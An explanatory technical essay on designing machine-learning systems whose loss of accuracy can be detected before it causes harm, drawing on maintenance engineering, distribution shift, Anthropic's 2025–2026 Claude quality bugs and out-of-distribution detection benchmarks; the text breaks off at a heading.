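# Engineering AI systems whose degradation is observable before failure

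## What wear is, and what it could mean for a learned system

Many engineered parts change measurably before they fail. A bearing runs hot, a beam cracks or a battery holds less charge, and someone who measures the change can replace the part in time. Learned systems, which are programs that get their behaviour from fitting a model to example data, also get worse in service. One that sorts medical images well in its first year may sort them badly in its third. Several fields, including reliability engineering, statistics and machine learning, bear on whether engineers can build such programs so that the decline can be measured before it does harm.

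### A crack that takes years

Until about 1990, manufacturers made many aluminium diving cylinders from an alloy called 6351-T6, which can crack slowly under constant pressure. This is called sustained load cracking. The cracks mostly start inside the neck, at or below the lowest screw thread, according to *Hazardous Materials* (2006), a safety rule from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). They then take years to reach the outer surface. *Sustained-load cracking*, a web page from the manufacturer Luxfer, gives eight years or more as the typical time before a leak, though an earlier bulletin, Luxfer (2000), gave four to nine. US rules require a full test every five years, so inspectors will have at least one chance to find a crack that takes eight years to cause a leak, but may have none if it takes only four.

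At the test, the inspector screws a plastic probe into the neck. The probe sets up eddy currents, which are small loops of current in the metal. A crack interrupts these currents and changes the electrical impedance that the instrument measures. Each thread that the crack crosses produces a blip on the display. The inspector counts the blips to find the crack's length in threads, and condemns the cylinder if the crack crosses more than two.

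NTIAC, a US centre for nondestructive testing, measured how well this works on 51 used cylinders, with three inspectors of differing skill for each method. On average, the eddy-current inspectors missed 4.4% of the 76 real flaws, compared with 6.6% for inspectors who used a lamp and a dental mirror, but they also raised about twice as many false alarms. NTIAC therefore recommended using the probe first and then checking with the mirror. The miss rates are slightly uncertain because NTIAC counted a flaw as real when at least seven of its nine inspections had found it. False alarms also waste effort. Luxfer took back about 1,200 cylinders of a different alloy after reports of cracks, tested them, and found no cracks.

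Even here the warning has limits. Most cracked cylinders leak rather than burst, but by 2006 PHMSA had learned of thirteen suspected ruptures since 1994, five of them with serious injuries. Metallurgists who examined several of the burst cylinders could not work out why they had not leaked first. Sometimes nobody had checked properly for cracks. *Are 6351-T6 Alloy Scuba Cylinders Safe to Use?*, a late 2017 article from the Divers Alert Network, describes two recent ruptures of cylinders that untrained testers had handled and that had never had an eddy-current test.

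Functional failure is the point at which a system no longer meets its stated requirement. The cylinder must hold its gas, so a leak is a functional failure. A health indicator is a measured quantity meant to follow the system's condition, which for the cylinder is the number of threads that a crack crosses. Lead time is the time between an alarm and functional failure. It can be no longer than the P-F interval, the maintenance engineering term for the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to functional failure.

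Engineers want a machine's health indicator to move in one direction over time, because damage to a machine in service does not undo itself. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (2025), a paper on rolling bearings, scores indicators partly on this property, called monotonicity. The score is the absolute difference between the number of steps at which the smoothed indicator rises and the number at which it falls, divided by the total number of steps. An indicator that moves in the same direction at every step scores 1. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) uses a related score, which measures how well the ranking of the readings by size agrees with their ranking by time.

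### Why a trained model does not wear

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed after training unless somebody changes them, so the model has nothing like the crack. Given the same image ten years later, a model with the same weights will produce the same answer, random settings aside. But the inputs, the right answers, and the software that connects the model to its work can all change.

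A little notation makes this exact. Write X for an input and Y for the right answer to it. The error rate of a fixed model is an average over the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each pair of input and right answer turns up, and which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

A fixed model's true error rate can change only if one of these factors changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, classifies these shifts by which part changes.

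Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a phone app that names garden birds from photographs might be trained on pictures from one summer. In winter, the backgrounds turn white and the birds fluff up their feathers. The correct label for a robin is still "robin", but the app now has to recognise it in pictures unlike any it learned from.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose another app uses photographs to tell residents which bin their rubbish belongs in, and the council changes its recycling rules so that yoghurt pots go in a different bin. The app's answer for the same photograph of a yoghurt pot is now wrong.

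*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, gives an ageing patient population as an example of covariate shift and a change in what radiologists consider a sign of disease as an example of concept shift. Guan and colleagues add label shift, in which the mix of right answers, P(Y), changes while the cases within each class look the same, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common. Real shifts tend to combine these types.

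Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how much quality models lose over time when nobody retrains them, which they called "AI aging". They chose 32 datasets without abrupt changes, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and trained four standard kinds of model on a year of data at a time. They then divided each model's error on later data by its error when new, so a value of 1 means the model is as good as it was at release. Quality fell over time in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then got worse quickly. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathology departments, points out that the 91% figure does not estimate the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

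Vela and colleagues also conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain the decline. Their evidence is consistent with both this conclusion and the formula above, though the two seem to conflict. On one dataset, drift too mild to alarm anyone watching the data caused a neural network to begin failing after a year of accurate predictions, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate throughout. The amount of drift is therefore a poor measure of damage unless one also knows which model it affects.

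A high score at release also doesn't mean a model will stay accurate. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested models on later data in three domains, one of them a collection of American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The models with the highest accuracy on their own period degraded fastest, because the fine details they relied on were often the ones that changed most over time. Large pretrained models, which use coarser features, were less accurate at first but degraded more slowly.

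Failures can also arise in the surrounding software. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and runs itself. In one case, somebody changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the routing rules no longer recognised it and the algorithm's weekly runs dropped to zero, which was easy to spot. A failure that was harder to spot involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, which increasingly crashed on large, finely sliced images from new CT scanners. Its monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%.

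Changes of this kind can also improve a model's performance. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, ran fixed models for breast cancer diagnosis on 385 cases, measured with both the old and the new version of an ultrasound scanner's software. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random cancer above a random benign lump, where 0.5 is guessing. With the new software, one model's score fell from 0.894 to 0.847, while two others rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934. Bearing wear does not reverse, but a learned system's performance can rise as well as fall, so engineers cannot assume that its health indicator will move in only one direction.

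### Failing in silence

The main danger is silent failure, in which accuracy falls but no monitored signal changes. Concept shift is the obvious cause. If the council changes its rules on rubbish, the photographs look the same and the app's confidence scores stay just as high, so only someone who knows the new rules can tell that the answers are wrong.

Inputs can also shift with little effect on accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector detected the change in the images after some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a similar episode at Clalit Health Services in Israel, where a new laboratory kit shifted the readings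 of a blood test used by a model of hospitalisation risk. Monitoring detected the shift within months, but the test had little weight in the model. An input alarm is therefore a reason to check accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

Relying on users to notice degradation is worse. Hospitals often leave monitoring to clinicians, who check manually and only occasionally. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that patients may already have been harmed by the time a clinician sees a decline. In maintenance terms, a warning that arrives after the harm has a lead time of zero or less.

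### Four questions

Four research traditions bear on the problem, and each began from its own question.

Roemer, Byington and colleagues (2011), in *Prognostics*, define prognostics as predicting when a component will stop performing its intended function, and they call the time until then its remaining useful life.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the model gets them right.

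Uncertainty estimation is the task of judging how likely an answer is to be wrong. Its standard is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often answers are correct. Of a hundred answers given with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct.

In selective prediction, a system can decline to answer cases it is unsure about. Declining reduces its coverage, the share of cases it answers, but may lower its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it does answer.

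Only prognostics deals with change over time. The other three look at one case at a time, and a single strange X-ray or hesitant answer is no evidence that a system is in decline. Detecting decline requires collecting many such cases and tracking the trend. According to Roemer and colleagues, forecasting from a trend suits systems that degrade slowly, will face a future load much like the past one, and have sensors good enough to show their current condition. A learned system may not meet these conditions. If a hospital replaces its scanners over a weekend, the first two no longer hold, and if nobody checks the system's answers, the third doesn't either.

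### An invented classifier

To compare the methods, suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort 1,000 chest X-rays a day into normal and abnormal. At release it gets 5% of them wrong, or 50 images a day. The hospital tolerates any error rate under 8%, so functional failure comes at 80 wrong images a day. After release the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. At that rate, the 3-point margin is gone in 15 weeks, and the classifier fails on day 105.

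Repair takes 30 days because the hospital must gather new images, have radiologists label them, retrain the model and test it. A useful alarm therefore has to come by day 75. On that day the error rate is about 7.1%, or 71 wrong images, up from 50, and the monitoring has to distinguish that increase from normal daily variation.

The steady rise is a simplifying assumption. Abrupt declines like those in the experiments of Vela and colleagues would give far less warning, and a single corrupted image can produce a confident wrong answer with no warning at all. The setting is more realistic. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting software report normal chest X-rays in the UK without a radiologist, which the law there does not yet allow. It notes that removing radiologists from the process also removes the usual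 audits, which look for discrepancies between reports. In the invented hospital, about 800 extra images would be misread by day 75, and nobody would be in a position to count them.

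## Defining failure and finding out whether it gives notice

The hypothetical hospital counts its classifier as failed once 8% of its answers are wrong. This definition is not yet precise enough to build a warning on, because two people could measure the same classifier in the same week and disagree about whether it had failed.

### Stating the requirement

NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) uses a pump as an example. The requirement has to specify the pump's flow rate, pressures and efficiency, not just that it moves water. The pump has failed when it misses any of these figures, even if it still turns, and wear doesn't count as failure until then.

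For the classifier, the hospital first has to decide which errors count. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 daily X-rays are abnormal. The 50 errors at release might be 10 missed abnormal X-rays and 40 false alarms, or 40 missed abnormal X-rays and 10 false alarms. Both give a 5% error rate, but in the second case the classifier passes one in five abnormal X-rays as normal.

An overall error rate can also hide a rise in errors for one group of patients. If 100 of the images come from portable machines, and the error rate on those rises from 5% to 30%, the overall rate reaches only 7.5%, which is still within the limit. The averaging period matters too. At the true error rate on day 75, which is 7.1%, chance will produce 80 or more wrong images about one day in seven, whereas a weekly average will very rarely cross 8%. A better requirement might set separate weekly limits for missed images and false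 alarms, and apply them to each type of scanner. The example keeps the single 8% limit to simplify the arithmetic.

The hospital also needs to know how accurate the model is on its own patients at the start. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked this. The other 39% can't tell whether their models meet the requirement, or by what margin. A model that performs far worse than advertised may fail its requirement on the first day. One widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUROC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, far below the advertised figure.

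### Listing the ways to lose it

The next step is to list the failure modes, the specific faults that can cause a functional failure. NASA's example is a motor driving a pump. The windings can burn out, the bearings can seize, the shaft can break, or the pump can slowly lose pressure until it no longer delivers enough. These faults all cause the same functional failure, but they develop at different speeds and show up in different measurements. A single health indicator for the pump would probably miss some of them.

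For each failure mode, the engineer asks whether it develops gradually or suddenly, what measurement would show it, how long the repair takes, and what the consequences would be. NASA points out that the same model of exhaust fan might serve a restroom or clear smoke from a burning building, and that the two uses need different maintenance.

In NASA's scheme, the answers lead the engineer to one of four decisions: service the item at fixed intervals, monitor its condition and act on the readings, let it fail and then repair it, or redesign the system or add a backup. Monitoring is the right choice only if the fault gives usable notice. A better monitor will not help with a fault that gives none, such as a single corrupted X-ray, and the hospital has to design the system to reduce the harm the fault does.

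### How often to look

A potential failure is the first detectable sign that a functional failure is coming, and it marks the start of the P-F interval. The sign usually appears some time after the damage begins. The delay depends on the instrument, so the P-F interval depends on both the fault and the check used to detect it.

For example, the invented classifier's error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week from the day of release. Suppose the hospital's checks can detect a rise only once it reaches one percentage point, which happens on day 35. Functional failure comes on day 105, so the P-F interval is 70 days. A check that could detect a rise of half a point would find it on about day 18 and lengthen the interval to about 87 days, although the classifier would be getting worse at the same speed.

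An inspection can find only what is already there when it takes place, so inspections must be closer together than the P-F interval. A common rule of thumb, which the trade site Maintenance World gives, is to inspect at half the interval. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* reports a more general rule that the US Naval Air Systems Command uses for failures that affect safety:

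I = P-F interval / n

Here I is the time between inspections, and n is the number of inspections that should fall within the P-F interval. With n = 2, the hospital would check the classifier every 35 days. In the worst case, one check falls just before the rise becomes detectable on day 35. The next comes on about day 70, which leaves 35 days for a 30-day repair. If that check misses the rise, the one after it falls on about day 105, when the classifier is failing.

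When repair is slow, it therefore makes sense to subtract the repair time first:

I = (P-F interval − repair time) / n

That leaves the hospital 40 usable days. Fitting three checks into that time means checking about every 13 days. In the worst case, the checks fall on days 48, 61 and 74, all before the day-75 deadline. If each check catches the problem 80% of the time and the misses are independent, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred. The misses wouldn't be independent if the hospital sampled only daytime X-rays, because every check would then miss a fault in the night-time scanner.

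Maintenance World adds that the average time between failures should not set the inspection interval. A fault that occurs once in ten years but gives two weeks' notice still needs a check at least every two weeks. Published P-F intervals are averages, so many failures develop faster than the stated figure, and a cautious engineer plans for the shorter intervals.

NASA advises checking three to four times as often once a reading passes its alert level, because a part's resistance to failure often falls faster and faster towards the end of its life. Quarterly vibration checks on a machine would then become checks every three or four weeks.

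### Why age is a poor guide

All this assumes that somebody is measuring the machine's condition. For much of the twentieth century, maintenance departments relied on age instead. They believed that because parts wear out, older equipment is more likely to fail, and so everything should be overhauled after a set number of hours.

F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines compared this belief with the airline's failure records and published the results in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense. For each type of item, they plotted the conditional probability of failure, the chance that an item that has survived to a given age will fail in the next interval. If the old belief were right, most of these curves would turn upwards at some age, which would be the time to overhaul the item.

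Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide to the 1978 data, groups the items by how their risk of failure changed with age. Only 4% followed the "bathtub curve" familiar from textbooks, in which risk is high at first, then low for a long time, then high again as wear sets in. Another 2% had a wear-out period at the end without the early failures. In 5%, risk rose slowly but never reached a clear wear-out age. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone, and most of those were at their riskiest when new.

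These figures describe one airline's equipment. According to Reliable, a Swedish study in 1973 and a US Navy study in 1982 found the same six shapes in different proportions, and the share with age-related patterns ranged from 8% to 23% across the three studies. In every study, more than three-quarters of failures had no link to age. Overhauls could also do harm, because taking apart and reassembling a machine that runs well exposes it again to the early failures of a new one.

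Even parts that wear out may not do so at a predictable age. NASA describes a test in which engineers ran 30 identical 6309 ball bearings until each failed from metal fatigue. The number of revolutions they lasted varied so widely that NASA rules out any effective maintenance schedule based on time. Replacing the bearings early would waste many good ones, and waiting longer would let many fail first.

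These bearings, and the airline's 89%, may still give warning before they fail. Car tyres pick up nails at random, so an old tyre is no more likely to get one tomorrow than a new tyre on the same road. But a nail often causes a slow leak, which a driver who checks the pressure can find several days before the tyre goes flat. Nowlan and Heap's curves show how risk varies with age across many items, but not whether a particular item changes measurably before it fails.

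This is why engineers moved towards monitoring condition, especially once cheap microprocessors made the measurements affordable in the 1980s and 1990s. NASA still recommends fixed intervals where failure is linked to age, as with corrosion, abrasion and metal fatigue. The 1978 report also lists inspections for silent failures, which check whether an item has already failed without the operators noticing. The usual example would be a standby generator, which can sit broken for months until someone tries to start it.

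Retraining a learned system on a fixed date is the equivalent of the scheduled overhaul. Whether that makes sense depends on how models lose accuracy.

### How models lose accuracy in service

In a 2022 experiment on "AI aging", Vela and colleagues plotted error against a model's age, much as Nowlan and Heap had plotted failures against the age of aircraft parts. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each with a random release date and a random delay before the test. They kept only pairings of model and dataset in which the model predicted well at release, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the data.

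Some pairings declined gradually and others suddenly. In others, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which a hospital monitoring only the average would have missed.

Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, even on airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern. Training a neural network on three months of weather instead of a full year made the seasonal swings in its error larger. A model like that can appear to fail every winter and recover every spring, so a monitor that compares this month with last month will raise false alarms.

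The experiment is limited as evidence about warning. The models were a linear regression, two methods built from decision trees and a simple neural network, all predicting numbers such as tomorrow's temperature, and much has changed since 2022. Vela and colleagues also left out datasets with abrupt changes, so the results cannot show how often such changes cause failures in practice. Each point on their curves comes from a separate simulated deployment. Such a pooled curve can climb fairly smoothly even if every model failed suddenly, provided the failures came at different ages and in different sizes. As with the bearings, the pooled results therefore don't show how much notice a single model gives.

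*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question because it follows individual models. The Dutch bank ING uses forecasting models to predict how much processor time and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. The study covers 16 series of readings, a processor series and a memory series from each of eight machines, from February to November 2023. The researchers trained a model for each series on the first eight weeks, tuned it on the next two, and then let it run without updates. They measured each forecast's error relative to the typical hour-to-hour change in the readings.

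Most models' errors stayed roughly constant, with small fluctuations. In the study, errors rose gradually for five of the sixteen series, all of them for memory. Other models got worse suddenly, and some recovered. On Machine 3, the error for processor use jumped in the first weeks and then fell sharply although nobody had changed the model, apparently because the machine had returned to its earlier pattern of use. Someone who fitted a trend line to the first few weeks would have wrongly forecast a failure.

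ING normally retrains its models every month. The researchers compared this with retraining only when a drift detector raised an alarm. The detector compares statistics such as the variance of the latest two weeks of readings with the same statistics for an eight-week reference period. Retraining only on alarms cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. On 15 of the 16 series, the average error stayed within 7% of what monthly retraining achieved, and on seven it was lower, so monthly retraining was often unnecessary for these models.

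The exception was memory use on Machine 3, where the error was 19% higher than with monthly retraining. This machine's readings changed often, suddenly and briefly. After each alarm, the detector has to collect new reference data before it can work again, and the researchers think it missed some changes because it was inactive when they happened. They suggest keeping periodic retraining for series like this one, which may change again before the detector has reset.

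Medical models can also decline gradually. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that tracked four models across 1.83 million records over two and a half years and found that performance fell gradually, most noticeably at one year. They also cite a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which the models' influence on treatment made their predictions less accurate over time. If doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers, the data include a high-risk patient who did well, which weakens the link the model learned between signs of risk and poor outcomes.

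### Sudden faults in Claude

Software faults tend to arrive differently. In August and September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a configuration error, corrupted some of the output. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and it affected one model for almost two weeks.

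The routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On August 29, engineers changed how the system spread its load across servers, and on August 31 the share peaked at 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected the same people repeatedly. About 30% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

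Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Their complaints initially looked like normal variation, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the routing bug began, and credits detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs. In a passage that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

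In maintenance terms, the routing bug had a P-F interval. It affected fewer than one request in a hundred for 24 days before it became serious. The evaluations measured the quality of answers, where so small a fault is hard to see. Counting the requests that arrived at the wrong kind of server might have revealed it without anyone judging an answer, but Anthropic was not monitoring that count.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026, involving three changes to the software around the models. On March 4, the company reduced Claude Code's default reasoning time to make it faster. On March 26, an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour instead began clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16, a new instruction to keep answers short made its programming worse. As before, users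 noticed the problems, but neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced them at first. The forgetfulness bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding its cause took more than a week. The short-answer instruction had also passed weeks of testing, but when the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3%.

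All three of the 2026 faults, and the worst stage of the 2025 routing bug, began with a software change. For faults like these, the date of the change is a better guide to when to inspect than a fixed schedule. Anthropic's response in 2026 partly follows this logic. The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised a trial period, followed by a gradual release, for any change that might reduce quality. A gradual release can create notice where there would otherwise be none, because if a bad update reaches 1% of users first, someone has a chance to find the fault before it reaches the rest.

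### Failure modes of the X-ray classifier

The steady decline in the invented hospital is therefore only one way its classifier could fail. Suppose the hospital replaces the scanners that take 400 of its 1,000 daily images, and the classifier's error rate on the new images is 15%. The overall error rate jumps from 5% to 9% on the first morning. Someone watching only the error rate would get no lead time, but the hospital ordered the scanners months earlier. It can test the classifier on sample images before the scanners arrive, or send the new images to radiologists until it has retrained the classifier.

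A bug in the preprocessing software, which prepares each image for the classifier, can be just as sudden. If an update reverses black and white, the images in the hospital's archive will still look normal, so a monitor has to check the images after preprocessing. Repair may take only hours, because engineers can restore the previous version.

A shift in the mix of patients is the most likely cause of a slow decline, though an outbreak can change the mix within days. A new diagnostic standard, such as treating faint shadows that radiologists used to ignore as abnormal, is a concept shift. It changes the correct labels but not the images, so no check on the images alone can detect it. Repairing the model may also take longer than the usual 30 days, because radiologists must relabel the old images before anyone can retrain the model on them.

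| Failure mode | Gradual or sudden? | Visible in the inputs? | Likely notice | Repair time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Sudden, on the day it enters service | Usually, in the image's appearance and the scanner's name in the file | None from the error rate; weeks or months from the purchase plan | 30 days to retrain; radiologists can read the new images meanwhile |
| Changing patients | Usually gradual; sudden in an outbreak | Often, in ages, referrals and the images themselves | 70 days in the worked example; little in an outbreak | 30 days |
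| Changed diagnostic standard | Sudden if a new rule takes effect; gradual if radiologists adopt it one by one | No | None from the images; weeks or months if the hospital hears of the new rule in advance | More than 30 days, because old labels need revising |
| Preprocessing bug | Usually sudden, after a software update | Usually, but only in images checked after preprocessing | None, unless the hospital tests the update first or releases it gradually | Hours, if engineers can restore the previous version |

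## Checking each input: out-of-distribution detection

A new scanner or a new group of patients changes the images that reach a hospital's image classifier. In principle, engineers can measure that change without waiting for a radiologist to identify the classifier's wrong answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to do this by scoring how similar each image is to the training data and flagging any image that scores below a threshold.

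### How a detector scores an image

Most detectors reuse numbers that the trained classifier already computes, without modifying the classifier. For each image, the classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. The second-to-last layer produces the features, a longer list of numbers that summarises the image.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the usual baseline. It converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

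MSP(x) = max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_c is the logit for class c. The energy score uses the same sum but doesn't divide by it:

Energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Some papers put a minus sign in front. In this form, a higher score means a more familiar image.

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives one image a logit of 6 for "normal" and 2 for "abnormal". The exponentials are about 403.4 and 7.4, which sum to 410.8. The MSP is 403.4 / 410.8 = 0.98, and the energy score is log 410.8 = 6.0. Another image gets logits of 1 and −3. Its exponentials are about 2.72 and 0.05, so its MSP is also 0.98, but its energy score is only 1.0. MSP depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 for both images, while the energy score also depends on how large they are. A detector that flags energy scores below 3 would flag only the second image.

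Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead:

M(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

Here z is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much the features usually vary and how they vary together. The formula measures how far the image lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual variation. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 4 away from the average on the first feature scores −(4 / 2)² = −4. An image only 2 away on the second feature scores −(2 / 0.5)² = −16, so it counts as much less familiar.

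To set the threshold, engineers usually score a held-out set of familiar images and choose the value that 95% of them pass. This requires no OOD images, but the detector will then flag 5% of familiar images. The miss rate, which the literature calls FPR95, is the share of OOD images that also pass. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random OOD one.

### Near and far inputs

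A holiday photograph sent to the X-ray classifier by mistake would be a far OOD input, because it looks nothing like the training data. A child's chest X-ray would be a near OOD input if the training images all came from adults. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier and found that the type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

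Most benchmarks treat ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a strong recent classifier and reported the best result for each OOD set:

| OOD set | Near or far | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
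| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic because a hospital can't choose its detector after seeing the images it needs to catch. The gap between near and far is wider for a single method. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18% of the images in Textures and 61% of those in NINCO. However, some of the older sets, including Textures, contain images that show ImageNet categories, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them.

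Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 photographs that got into ImageNet by mistake, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They are hard to detect because people have already mistaken them for ImageNet categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried various combinations of model and detector, and none had a miss rate below 51%. The best one used a model that compares images with written names. A language model supplied the names of about 20 lookalikes for each ImageNet category, and the detector flagged images that matched the lookalikes better than the categories. When the researchers instead supplied the true names of the 522 unfamiliar things, the miss rate fell to 6%, which shows that the model could already tell these images apart when given the right names.

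Good results on ImageNet may not carry over to other uses. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 17 kinds of familiar data, and each detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one kind. A score based on softmax probability did better than the largest logit on ImageNet, but with bird photographs as the familiar data, it missed 23% of OOD images while the largest logit missed 2%.

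Medical images seem particularly difficult. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), detectors that do well on varied photographs get worse when all the training images come from one narrow field. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a classifier of surgical instruments. Its confidence averaged 79% when it labelled familiar images as a "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images from an unfamiliar dataset. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs averaged an AUROC of 0.337 on that dataset, which is worse than guessing.

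### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scoring formulas cannot fix such failures. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, but those features may not separate these classes from other inputs.

To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

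Because three classes is a toy problem, Li and colleagues also examined four classifiers trained on all of ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear classifier on its features for both familiar and OOD images, which gave the linear classifier information that no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the hard OOD sets from ImageNet when tested on new images from the same sources. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

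A detector can also fail to find a relevant difference that the features contain. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and kept whichever number of components worked best on a given OOD set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but components chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

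Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the same problem in detectors trained on OOD examples. With ImageNet as the familiar data, a linear detector had an AUROC of 0.989 on new images from an OOD dataset it had trained on, but 0.917 on a dataset it had never seen. With CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, as the familiar data, AUROC dropped from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple score that used no OOD data. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Training on more OOD datasets narrowed the gap but did not close it. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did no harm.

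Logit-based scores have a different weakness because they measure doubt about which known label fits. A photograph that shows two ImageNet objects is familiar but ambiguous, and these scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also produce very little doubt. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gave some pictures of clothing low uncertainty and some digits high uncertainty. Li and colleagues say that ensembles, which combine several models, have the same weakness because they also estimate uncertainty about the label.

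Modelling the training data directly doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD is proportional to a ratio:

P(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A model of the training data can estimate p(x), the denominator of the ratio. The numerator depends on what OOD inputs look like, which nobody knows before deployment. Li and colleagues call the whole approach misdirected for this reason.

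The obvious remedies have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but failed on hamsters and mice. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%. That could be a poor result for the hospital, which would rather have a classifier that reads images from a new scanner correctly than one that flags them all. Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide which of these they want before choosing a method.

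### The defence

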